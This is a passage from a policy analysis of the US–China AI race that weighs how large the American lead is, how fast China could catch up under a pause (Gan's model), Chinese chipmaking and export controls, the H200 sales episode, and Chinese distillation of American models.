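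The American lead appears to have shrunk since early 2025, though it may be widening again. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were six to ten months behind closed ones at the start of 2025 and later four to seven, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. These figures are a fair guide to the American lead because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. In September, Mozilla still put the lag at four months (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). By November, the lag in hacking was six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and Tom's Hardware thought the general gap could reach nine.

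The lead narrowed from early 2025 to the summer of 2026 and has probably widened a little since. Part of this movement comes from release dates. The measured lag grows until the next Chinese model appears and drops that day, so the lead can seem to be shrinking in July and growing in November. About six months is a reasonable central estimate for released models, and *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reports that most Western experts say the same. Trump's figure of one to two years is hard to reconcile with any of the year's test results.

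### Unreleased models, compute and industrial use

American companies use their strongest models internally before they sell them. One commentator estimates that the internal models are four to six months ahead of the released ones and that Chinese models are six to seven months behind the internal ones (*Are Chinese AI models actually catching up?*). Together, these estimates would put Chinese models no more than three months behind released American ones. CAISI has found a larger gap, so if it is right, at least one of the estimates is probably wrong. Nobody outside the companies can check the figures, and Chinese companies may be holding models back too. An agreement that froze training would also freeze the internal models, so the lead Washington preserved or gave up might be several months longer than the lead measured from released models.

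The American advantage in compute is much larger. McGuire expects China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms do. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers, Minimax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), combined.

Surprisingly little of this advantage shows up in the models. Epoch AI estimates that Elon Musk's xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking followed four months later with 4.2 × 10²⁴, less than a hundredth as many, and scored 145 on Epoch's index against Grok's 147. The Grok figure is speculative, and xAI may have used its chips badly. Still, if a hundredfold difference in compute gave xAI a lead of only a few months, that suggests much of Chinese companies' progress comes from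 somewhere other than their own chips. Washington cannot assume that a widening gap in compute will produce an equally wide gap in model performance.

China is ahead in some kinds of industrial use. It installs industrial robots at nearly nine times the American rate, according to the AI Index. Developers everywhere also build on the models Chinese companies publish. In *Two Loops*, a staff paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on one download site. But Chinese businesses as a whole adopt cloud computing at only half the American rate, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding writes in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Private investors put $259 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12 billion in China.

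This comparison matters because people often object to any slowdown by arguing that if the United States is good at the frontier and China is good at using AI, a pause at the frontier would take away America's advantage and leave China's alone. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, thinks people who argue this often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. Ding's figures support that view for offices and cloud software. The robots are harder to dismiss, though a factory robot is often a fairly simple machine that needs nothing close to a frontier model.

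### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

If American companies stopped today and Chinese ones did not, China could take a year to close its six-month gap with the United States. *Agreements Have a Clock*, a paper by the Texas A&M University economist Gan (2026), explains why.

In Gan's model the follower makes progress in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount *a* each month. It also learns from, copies or steals the leader's work, which is technology spillover, and this closes a fixed share *d* of whatever gap *G* remains. The follower's total speed is therefore *a* + *dG*. If the leader has been moving at that same speed, the raw lead is

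raw lead = *G* / (*a* + *dG*)

Once the leader stops, the follower has less to copy every month, because the gap is closing. Its speed falls from *a* + *dG* towards *a* alone. The catch-up time, the months it needs to draw level with a leader that has stopped, is

catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) / *d*, where *u* = *dG* / *a*

Here *u* is the ratio of spillover to own research at the moment of the halt. The logarithm appears because the sum *G* + *a*/*d* shrinks by the same proportion every month. The gap reaches zero once this sum has fallen by a factor of 1 + *u*, which takes ln(1 + *u*)/*d* months at a rate of *d* a month.

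In a hypothetical case, the follower starts 100 points behind and advances each month by 3.4 points from its own research plus 13.3% of the remaining gap from spillover. Before the leader halts, the follower advances 16.7 points a month, so it is six months behind. After the halt, the gap falls to 59 points in three months and 31 in six, when the follower is moving at less than half its original speed. The gap is still about 12 points after nine months and closes only in the twelfth.

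If the follower did everything for itself, *u* would be zero and it would catch up in exactly the raw lead. The more it depends on the leader, the longer the last stretch takes. Gan uses this to reason backwards. The AI Futures Project proposed a raw lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of roughly twelve, and for each raw lead only one level of dependence fits:

| Raw lead | Catch-up time | Catch-up time ÷ raw lead | *u* | Share of the follower's progress that comes from spillover |
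|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 3.0 | 15.8 | 94% |
| 6 months | 12 months | 2.0 | 3.9 | 80% |
| 8 months | 12 months | 1.5 | 1.4 | 58% |

Nobody has measured these shares. The twelve months and the raw leads are the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan calls the inputs illustrative. The table can still be used to check whether someone's opinions are consistent. Anyone who believes that China is four months behind but would need a year to catch a halted leader also has to believe that Chinese companies contribute almost nothing to their own progress. Someone who thinks Moonshot and DeepSeek do serious research of their own should expect a catch-up time not much longer than the raw lead.

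Twelve months may be too long even if the shares are right. In this version of the model, Gan holds the follower's own research steady when the leader stops, but a Chinese company with less and less to copy would presumably move people and chips to its own experiments, so *a* would rise.

Gan also works out what happens if the leader slows down without stopping. The follower never overtakes as long as the leader moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, *a*. In the 100-point example, *a* is only a fifth of the leader's original speed, so American companies could slow down a great deal and stay in front. At half speed, though, their lead would settle at about 37 points, and if they later had to stop completely, the follower would catch up in less than seven months instead of twelve.

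In a futer version of the model, compute doubles every six months and better models speed up research. The leader can then keep its lead by using 0.86% of its compute to make models more capable, compared with 50% at full speed. The figure is so low because the model assumes that the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed when both have the same capability, and that research speed rises only with the square root of compute. Matching 13% of the speed therefore takes less than 2% of the research compute used at full speed. If the leader uses only 0.5% of its compute on capability and a quarter on safety, it loses its lead after about 20 months. The 13% depends on the assumed twelve-month catch-up time, so it would be a mistake to set an industry's compute use by it.

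### What would lengthen or shorten the lead

McGuire believes much tighter export controls could stretch the lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. That would require closing every remaining gap in the controls. The rule of 16 November has already narrowed one, the rental of chips abroad. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, says Z.ai has allegedly delayed its releases because it has fewer advanced chips. American developers have also made it harder to train other models on their models' outputs, a practice called distillation. The lead should grow if the export controls and the limits on distillation both hold.

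An eighteen-month lead would still exceed the widest gap in Epoch AI's record since 2023, which is fourteen months and dates from a different period of AI. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 stayed at the top of its index for about a year after March 2023, but no model since has held first place for much more than three months. McGuire offers no calculation for the higher figure. It may be right if compute matters more with each generation, as McGuire expects, but the example of Grok and Kimi suggests otherwise.

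Gan's model gives a more modest idea of what such policies can do. It starts from the same six-month lag each time and changes one thing about the follower:

| Change to the follower | Months needed to catch a leader that has stopped |
|---|---|
| No change | 12.0 |
| Its research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 |
| Its own research is a quarter slower | 13.5 |
| Spillover closes the gap half as fast | 14.9 |
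| It does more of its own research, and spillover falls from 81% to 41% of its progress | 7.6 |
| It does all its own research | 6.0 |
| It does all its own research and has as much research capacity as the leader | 4.4 |

The first three changes, which resemble export controls and better security, add between one and three months. Over several years, such policies could also widen the six-month lag itself, a possibility Gan's cases don't cover. Washington should worry about the last three. If China replaced copying with its own research, it could be as far behind as before yet catch up in half the time or less, and no benchmark would show the change. This is one way controls could backfire, if they push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient.

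A lead of the same length could be worth more once AI does AI research. In Gan's scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating the engineering work in AI research to surpassing human scientists in every field. The first half of that progress takes 15 months and the second half takes three, so a follower six months behind would be less than halfway when the leader finished. Thezvi similarly wrote that Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, but that "the months are denser now".

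China has some advantages. It can learn from whatever American companies publish or sell. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence thinks Chinese researchers are also getting better at tuning models to the chips they have, which would make the controls less effective. Qian examines two other advantages that people often mention, electricity and data, and finds that neither helps much. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power is no help without chips. Companies in both countries train on much the same internet data, and about 1.1% of internet content is in Chinese.

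### Whether a fading lead is a reason to sign now

Ding doubts that being a few months ahead or behind will decide anything. In May 2026 Anthropic published a paper with two scenarios for 2028, one in which America has a commanding lead and one in which China is level with it. Ding replied in ChinAI that people in the field have predicted since at least 2017 that transformative AI would arrive within two years. His stronger argument is that a breakthrough takes time to have an effect. Electricity took decades to change armies, and it did so mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. Companies must reorganise before they benefit much from a new general-purpose technology. Three OpenAI engineers who built a product entirely with AI-written code spent every Friday for a while cleaning up the code.

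If AI takes ten years to affect national power, a six-month lead in models is nearly worthless, and Washington needs neither to protect it nor to hurry to trade it. The long-run harms of export controls, such as a stronger Chinese chip industry, would then matter more than the months they add to the lead.

Ding is probably right about factories and armies. Hacking is different, because an attacker can use a new model on the day it is finished, without retraining a workforce. McGuire says that models' hacking abilities double every four months. Ding replies that defenders can use the same models, and that when the software maker Mozilla tried one on its own code, many of its systems turned out to be fairly well hardened. But most hospitals and water companies have nothing like Mozilla's security team. Ding also concedes that AI might spread faster than earlier technologies if it speeds up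 its own development, a possibility that arguably deserves more than a sentence.

Even if the months do matter, the argument for trading a fading lead is weak because Chinese leaders can also track the gap on benchmarks. If they expect to catch up anyway, they have little reason to make concessions. McGuire argues that China will not accept real limits as long as it thinks it can catch up, and concludes that Washington should widen the lead first and negotiate afterwards. On this view, a fading lead would win substantial concessions only if Beijing were more pessimistic about China's prospects than Washington was, which could happen after an autumn like the last one.

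Waiting for a bigger lead has no obvious end point. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. In practice, they seemed to think a bigger lead was always better. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows, and should therefore make it as large as possible. Without a threshold, a government following that advice would never reach the point of slowing down. A government that intends to negotiate from strength would have to decide in advance how large a lead is enough, for instance a twelve-month Chinese lag on CAISI's tests for two releases in a row.

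Even a large lead gives only a limited amount of time. By Gan's numbers, American companies could pause for about a year before China caught up. Plan A proposes delaying superintelligence by roughly ten years. The lead alone might provide a few more months for safety research, but if that research needs years, the United States will need China's agreement whether the lead is six months or twenty-four.

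The better reason to sign while ahead is that a lead protects against cheating. If China secretly broke a pause, the United States would have until China caught up to notice and respond. Gan estimates that deterring a follower with as much research capacity as the leader would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring one that depends heavily on spillover, even if both followers were six months behind. Washington could therefore police a strict agreement more easily now than after China had built up its own research and chips, even if the gap on the benchmarks never narrowed.

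## Work out what a deal would do to Chinese chipmaking

China makes about 2% as much AI computing power as the United States, and most forecasts show that figure falling over the next two years. An agreement could keep China that far behind or help it catch up, depending mainly on what Washington offers in return. The most debated offer in Washington is to sell China American chips so that its companies need Chinese ones less. The Trump administration has been trying this since 2025, so there is some evidence on whether it works.

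### Chinese production in late 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier of AI chips, produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will produce about 1.5 million in 2026. It expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million in 2026. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its best current model, a version of the Ascend 950, does about half as many calculations a second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Adjusting for speed, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will be equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million.

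Even 880,000 overstates what China could make alone, because about a third of Huawei's chips contain foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of it before the American controls of December 2024 took effect, and they have smuggled in more since. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Its estimate for 2026 breaks down as follows:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
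|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory of a more ordinary type, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, is expanding quickly. SemiAnalysis expects it to devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. *Escape Velocity*, an analysis by the consultancy Futurum, puts China one generation behind in HBM, while Epoch AI puts it two behind. For now, the shortage of Chinese HBM matters more than its quality. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia can get 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers.

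SMIC makes Huawei's processors but cannot buy extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. It uses an older type and exposes the same layer several times to get finer patterns, which is slow and adds cost. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI doubts that China will have advanced lithography machines of its own before 2030.

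Yield, the share of chips that work, is another problem. Defects fall roughly evenly across a wafer, so a large chip is more likely to contain one. The yield is roughly *e*^(−*DA*), where *D* is the number of defects per unit of area and *A* is the chip's area. In Epoch AI's example, a factory with a 70% yield on phone chips of 137 square millimetres would have a yield of only 12% on chips of 800 square millimetres. Huawei has cut its AI processors from about 665 square millimetres to 400, probably for this reason. At the same defect rate, that would raise the yield from 18% to 35%.

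Huawei has no trouble selling what it makes. It expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips this year, up from $7.5 billion (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*). In September, the business magazine Inc. Russia reported that Huawei had raised the price of the Ascend 950DT by 60% because components are scarce. Huawei announced the same month that its next chip, the Ascend 960, would be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule (City News Service, *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*). It also conceded that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*), and finishing a design early does not relieve a shortage of memory.

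### Why the published ratios differ

McGuire's figure of 2% is one of several estimates for 2026. Phillips-Robins (2025), in *Don’t Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, wrote that American firms would make at least fifty times as many chips as Chinese ones, adjusted for performance, which is the same as saying 2% or less. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to a Senate committee, gave a range of 1–2% from the Institute for Progress. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, put it below 1%. Epoch AI's figures work out at nearly 4%. The estimates differ largely because they count different things:

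| Source | Chinese side | American side | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | All Huawei chips, including those with foreign memory | Nvidia only | Just under 4% |
| Epoch AI | Huawei chips with Chinese HBM | Nvidia only | About 0.5% |
| McGuire | All Chinese production | All American firms | About 2% |
| Phillips-Robins | All Chinese production | All American firms | At most 2% |
| Feith | Huawei only | All American firms | 1–2% |
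| Bresnick | 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips | Huawei's American competitors | Under 1% |

Bresnick's figure looks a little low. By Epoch AI's numbers, 750,000 of the newest chips equal about 380,000 H100s, or 1.6% of Nvidia's output. Including Google and other American chip designers would reduce that share, though perhaps not to Bresnick's figure. A fair estimate for Chinese production as a whole is 2%.

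Chinese companies have more compute than China's chip factories supply. Feith cites an independent estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The central estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country.

Starting from 2%, China's share would reach parity in ln 50 / ln 2 = 5.6 years if it doubled every year, or ln 50 / ln 3 = 3.6 years if it tripled. That would be between 2030 and 2032. But American output is growing too. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's to reach nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028, which means it roughly doubles each year. China would therefore have to about quadruple its output every year to double its share.

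None of these forecasts comes close to that. If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, it would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Even when McGuire doubles his estimate of Huawei's chip production in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Huawei's output falls from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Chinese memory production grows eighteenfold and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, which is still less than a fifth of what Nvidia should make in 2028.

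An agreement could change how soon China catches up by slowing the growth of American chip production. If American output stayed flat while Chinese output doubled each year, China would reach parity in yearly production after 5.6 years, but it would still have far fewer chips in total. In the sixth year of production, Chinese factories would make 64% as much compute as American ones, but China's total since the start would be only 21% of the American total. A deal that limited yearly output would therefore preserve much of the American advantage for years, while one that gave both countries the same total compute would end it.

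### How a deal could slow Chinese chipmaking

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued for years that Washington should fight Chinese chipmakers by competing with them. "Shielding Chinese chipmakers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad", he said in May 2025, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's Hopper GPUs are now dead to the Chinese market*. The Trump administration later adopted a similar argument. As Phillips-Robins describes it, Nvidia would draw customers away from Chinese companies, depriving them of the revenue and experience they need to improve their products.

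The point about experience is plausible. Huawei's software for programming its chips is years behind Nvidia's. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. Customers who run into such problems find faults that Huawei can then fix. If those customers went back to Nvidia, Huawei's software would improve more slowly.

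The point about revenue is weaker, because Huawei already has more orders than it can fill. American chips would at first go to buyers Huawei could not supply. They would have to meet nearly all of that unmet demand before Huawei lost many sales, and by then China would have a great deal of American compute. According to Phillips-Robins, the Institute for Progress thought China would buy more than 2 million H200s in a year if nobody limited sales. The American advantage in installed compute would shrink from more than tenfold to between 1.2-fold and fivefold. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

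Limits on factories, enforced by audits like those in Plan A, would be more direct. HBM is the obvious target, since Huawei lacks it most and few Chinese firms make it. If CXMT stayed at 30,000 HBM wafers a month, it would make less than a third of what SemiAnalysis expects at the end of 2028.

Huawei could get around part of such a limit. The Ascend 950PR already works without HBM, and Huawei could design more chips like it, though they would be slower at some tasks. Huawei also plans to make up for SMIC's lower density by stacking one layer of processor circuits on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It plans to spend several years perfecting this in phone chips before first using it in an Ascend chip in 2030. A limit on AI chips alone wouldn't restrict the work on phone chips. Extending the limit to phone chips and ordinary memory would put foreign auditors in much of the Chinese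 electronics industry, and Beijing probably wouldn't agree to that.

Slower progress at the frontier would also weaken the case for a crash programme. The compute needed for a leading training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to McGuire, and a country that expects this to continue has good reason to pay for inferior chips now. If both sides stopped making their training runs larger, China could wait for better chips. But Beijing wants companies to use domestic chips mainly for inference (running finished models for users), and demand for inference would keep growing during a halt in training. Morgan Stanley, quoted by Tom's Hardware, expects the Chinese AI chip market to reach $67 billion by 2030.

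### How a deal could fail or backfire

Beijing's push for self-sufficiency is older than the chip controls, so it would probably outlast them. Feith points out that China also became dominant or self-sufficient in high-speed rail, solar panels, batteries and drones, none of which faced comparable American controls. The policy has powerful backing from Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, who runs both the top science and technology commission and the group that steers research money to "bottleneck technologies" in chipmaking, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*.

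Bresnick says China is buying American chips while working to replace them. The government has told data centres to get more than half their chips from Chinese producers and chip factories to get half their tools from Chinese suppliers. AI companies still use American hardware wherever they can. Bresnick concludes that relaxing the export controls makes this strategy easier, because China can stay competitive in AI while its chip industry catches up.

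A treaty might even give China more reason to build its own chip factories, as insurance. The more it relied on American chips under a deal, the more it would lose if the deal collapsed.

Relaxing the controls on chipmaking tools would be the concession most likely to backfire. Feith says that finished chips add to China's compute now, while the tools let it make advanced chips in the future. Phillips-Robins is much less worried about selling H200s, but he also thinks Washington should tighten the rules on tools. He argues that even a plan to let Nvidia take Huawei's customers would work best if the Netherlands stopped ASML from selling China any immersion lithography machines, which SMIC depends on. Dutch rules now block these sales to only some Chinese companies.

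The controls already let China buy most of the machines that bond one layer of chips to another, which Huawei needs for LogicFolding. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch company that makes these machines, rose from 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. The uncontrolled tools that Epoch AI lists are roughly what Huawei needs to stack two layers, but the controls still hamper stacking three or more.

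### What happened when Washington sold the chips

Nvidia once had about 95% of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips, and China provided roughly a quarter of its data-centre revenue, according to Quartz's *Nvidia has been basically wiped out in China*. By early 2025 the best chip it could sell there was the H20, a weakened version made to comply with US export controls. Washington blocked H20 sales in April 2025. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion worth of the chips that quarter but could not ship another $2.5 billion worth, and it expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter.

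In July the administration allowed H20 exports again. Nvidia later agreed to give the US government a share of the revenue. Beijing then warned state-linked firms against Nvidia's chips, citing national security, and urged them to buy Chinese ones. In October Huang said Nvidia's share of the market had fallen to zero.

In December 2025, McGuire argued that Beijing was almost certainly refusing the H20 as a tactic to negotiate for something better. That theory was already being tested, because on 8 December Trump had approved sales of the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20, in return for a 25% cut of the sales. Chinese officials held emergency meetings. One proposal would have made companies buy a set ratio of domestic chips with every H200, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025).

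The American rule, which followed in January 2026, let Nvidia send China at most half as many of the chips as it sold to American customers, and required independent laboratories in the United States to test them first. The government collected its 25% as a tariff when the chips entered the United States on their way to China (Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*). This detour reportedly made Beijing worry that someone could plant hidden vulnerabilities in the chips (Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*).

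By May, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had not delivered any. Buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, a source told Reuters (*US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms*, Khaleej Times, 2026). In July, Chinese officials told several companies that they could import limited numbers for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all. The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Most of the chips that Washington allowed each company to buy had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

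In November several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports (CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. Divided among the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, that would be only $4,000 each, a small fraction of the price, so Nvidia presumably booked most of them in other quarters or has not sold them yet.

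Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping these chips to China and gave no reason (The Standard's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*). The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Huang had left the company the week before, amid a scandal over an affair with a woman whom American authorities were investigating for possible links to chip smuggling and Chinese intelligence. The halt may therefore have more to do with American politics than with Chinese demand.

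The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have roughly two-thirds as much computing power as everything Huawei will make in 2026, since an H200 calculates about as fast as an H100. Chinese companies badly want them. CNA reports that the price of a server with eight H200s roughly tripled in a year on the mainland's unofficial market, to about $900,000. Beijing kept most of the chips out anyway. A government that only wanted better terms would be unlikely to go without this much compute for so long, though Beijing might still be holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, a possibility Feith raises.

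This weakens the dependence argument. Nvidia can offer a better chip, and Chinese companies will want it, but Beijing decides how many they get. So far Beijing has let in enough to help companies train AI models, but not enough to hurt Huawei.

However, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card, the RTX Pro 5500, worth over $35 billion at list price, according to CNA. That is almost three times Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for the year. Epoch AI compares Huawei's most numerous chip, the Ascend 950PR, to another card in the same Nvidia line, so the RTX Pro 5500 would probably compete with Huawei's chips more directly than the H200 does. If Beijing lets all the cards in, Huang's argument will look stronger. But companies also ordered H200s, and an order doesn't guarantee that Beijing will allow the import.

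A full agreement would differ from the H200 offer, in which Washington asked Beijing for no limits on AI and could cancel the licences whenever it liked. The H200 was already two generations old, and Beijing might respond differently to a treaty that guaranteed a supply of newer chips for ten years. The episode also can't show how much business Huawei would lose in open competition, because Huawei sold nearly everything it could make. But Beijing would probably go on rationing American chips under a treaty, because it would still fear dependence and hidden flaws.

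### Whether the controls speed up or slow down self-sufficiency

Critics of the chip controls say the controls push China to build its own industry faster. Jin and colleagues cite research that found China replaced more foreign products with domestic ones after the restrictions. In their own data, Chinese developers made working copies of open-source language-model projects much more often around major American policy events. Copies rose by 0.143 per project per week for projects linked to China and by 0.012 for those linked to the United States. Chinese researchers also turned towards methods that save compute. These are correlations, and China was promoting open-source software before the chip controls began, but the timing is consistent with the critics' claim.

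Supporters say Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia, which they take as evidence that the controls work. Feith told the Senate committee, "Reducing controls would not prevent Chinese indigenization – it would subsidize it."

Both sides have a point, because the export controls increased demand for Chinese chips but also made them harder to produce. The controls gave Beijing a reason to spend more and sent Huawei customers who once bought from Nvidia. Huawei's $12 billion in revenue is evidence of that demand. But the controls also cut off foreign memory and the best lithography machines, and Huawei now relies on a shrinking stockpile of foreign memory.

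Until about 2030, the limits on supply look stronger. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so extra demand mostly raises its prices. After that, the answer is less clear. If CXMT expands as planned and LogicFolding works on large chips, the money China spent because of the controls may have paid for an industry that no longer needs foreign suppliers.

The controls on tools and memory are therefore worth much more to Washington in an agreement than the ban on finished chips, because lifting them would remove what is holding Chinese production back. The ban has already provoked investment that lifting it now would not undo. If Washington has to offer hardware to get a deal, it would do better to offer a fixed number of finished chips. Phillips-Robins thinks that selling a couple of hundred thousand H200s would leave the American advantage largely intact, partly because many would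 replace chips that Chinese companies now smuggle in or rent abroad.

### Why waiting makes a later deal harder to check

Washington can question Nvidia and TSMC, which both keep records of Nvidia's chips, but the records of chips that SMIC makes for Huawei are all in China. Outsiders already struggle to estimate how many such chips there are. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. According to McGuire, people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000 for Huawei alone. Some of the difference may come from chips with processors that TSMC unknowingly made for Huawei, but an inspector would have to find those too.

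The number of places to inspect is growing too. Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are increasing production of their own AI chips, and several smaller memory makers may be producing HBM by 2030. Huawei is adding two factories whose ownership is unclear, according to Tom's Hardware.

If China hid 1% of the chips Huawei makes in 2026, it would have the equivalent of about 8,800 H100s, enough for a modest data centre. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, 1% of that year's chips would equal 120,000 to 180,000 H100s, enough for a serious secret project. That is around half the computing power of xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the largest data centre in operation when McGuire wrote in December 2025.

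Chinese AI companies still depend heavily on foreign chips and memory, so an agreement signed now could use the records of a few foreign firms to account for much of their compute. Those records will cover less of it each year as Chinese companies turn to other suppliers. American importers made a similar switch during the trade war. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* recounts that China's share of direct American imports fell by eight percentage points between 2017 and 2024, but total imports kept rising as companies bought from Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan instead.

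Huawei's total output should grow slowly at first, because its foreign memory is running out. With Chinese HBM alone, it would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, compared with 880,000 using memory from all sources in 2026. Washington would therefore lose little by spending a year or two negotiating better terms. The larger increase comes around 2030. Until then, if Washington let China buy a limited number of American chips, it would at least know how many there were, an advantage Huang seldom mentioned.

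## Work out what a deal would do to the contest over talent and secrets

Chinese AI developers depend on American know-how as well as American chips. They train their models on the outputs of American models, benefit from theft by insiders and hackers, hire people who learned their skills in the United States, and read what Americans publish. An agreement could narrow some of these channels, but the most ambitious proposals would greatly widen others.

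### Distillation

Companies routinely distil their own models, sending them huge numbers of requests and using the answers to train smaller, cheaper versions. American companies object when Chinese rivals distil American models, partly because the American companies do not offer their services in China. Chinese developers get access through resellers called transfer stations, which open accounts under false names and pass along the developers' requests.

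According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies had sent its Claude models more than 16 million requests by February, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax sent over 13 million of them, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek only 150,000. The counts in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which came out in September, are much higher:

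| Developer | Period in 2026 | Requests answered (at least) | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

These numbers are a poor guide to how much training material the companies collected. Zhipu used most of its requests to clean up answers it already had. Moonshot and DeepSeek, according to Anthropic, secretly forwarded some of their customers' questions to Claude and passed off the answers as the work of their own models. Moonshot kept at least some of those exchanges for training. But the table leaves out answers that Chinese companies bought. SenseTime got transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax set up a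 shell company that resells access to American models, apparently to keep copies.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so its word alone would not settle the matter. OpenAI made similar complaints about DeepSeek in a February letter to Congress, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. It also accused Moonshot on 30 September, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), and thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

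The agencies' advisory is careless in at least one place. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, so neither could have been used to train the original R1 and V3, though they might have been used for later versions. The agencies also wrote that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. When American officials accused Moonshot of theft in July, AI researchers objected that there was no evidence of distillation, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026).

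China's Commerce Ministry called the September accusations baseless. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that everyone uses, and that American companies distil Chinese models too (statement translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to requests for comment (AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026)).

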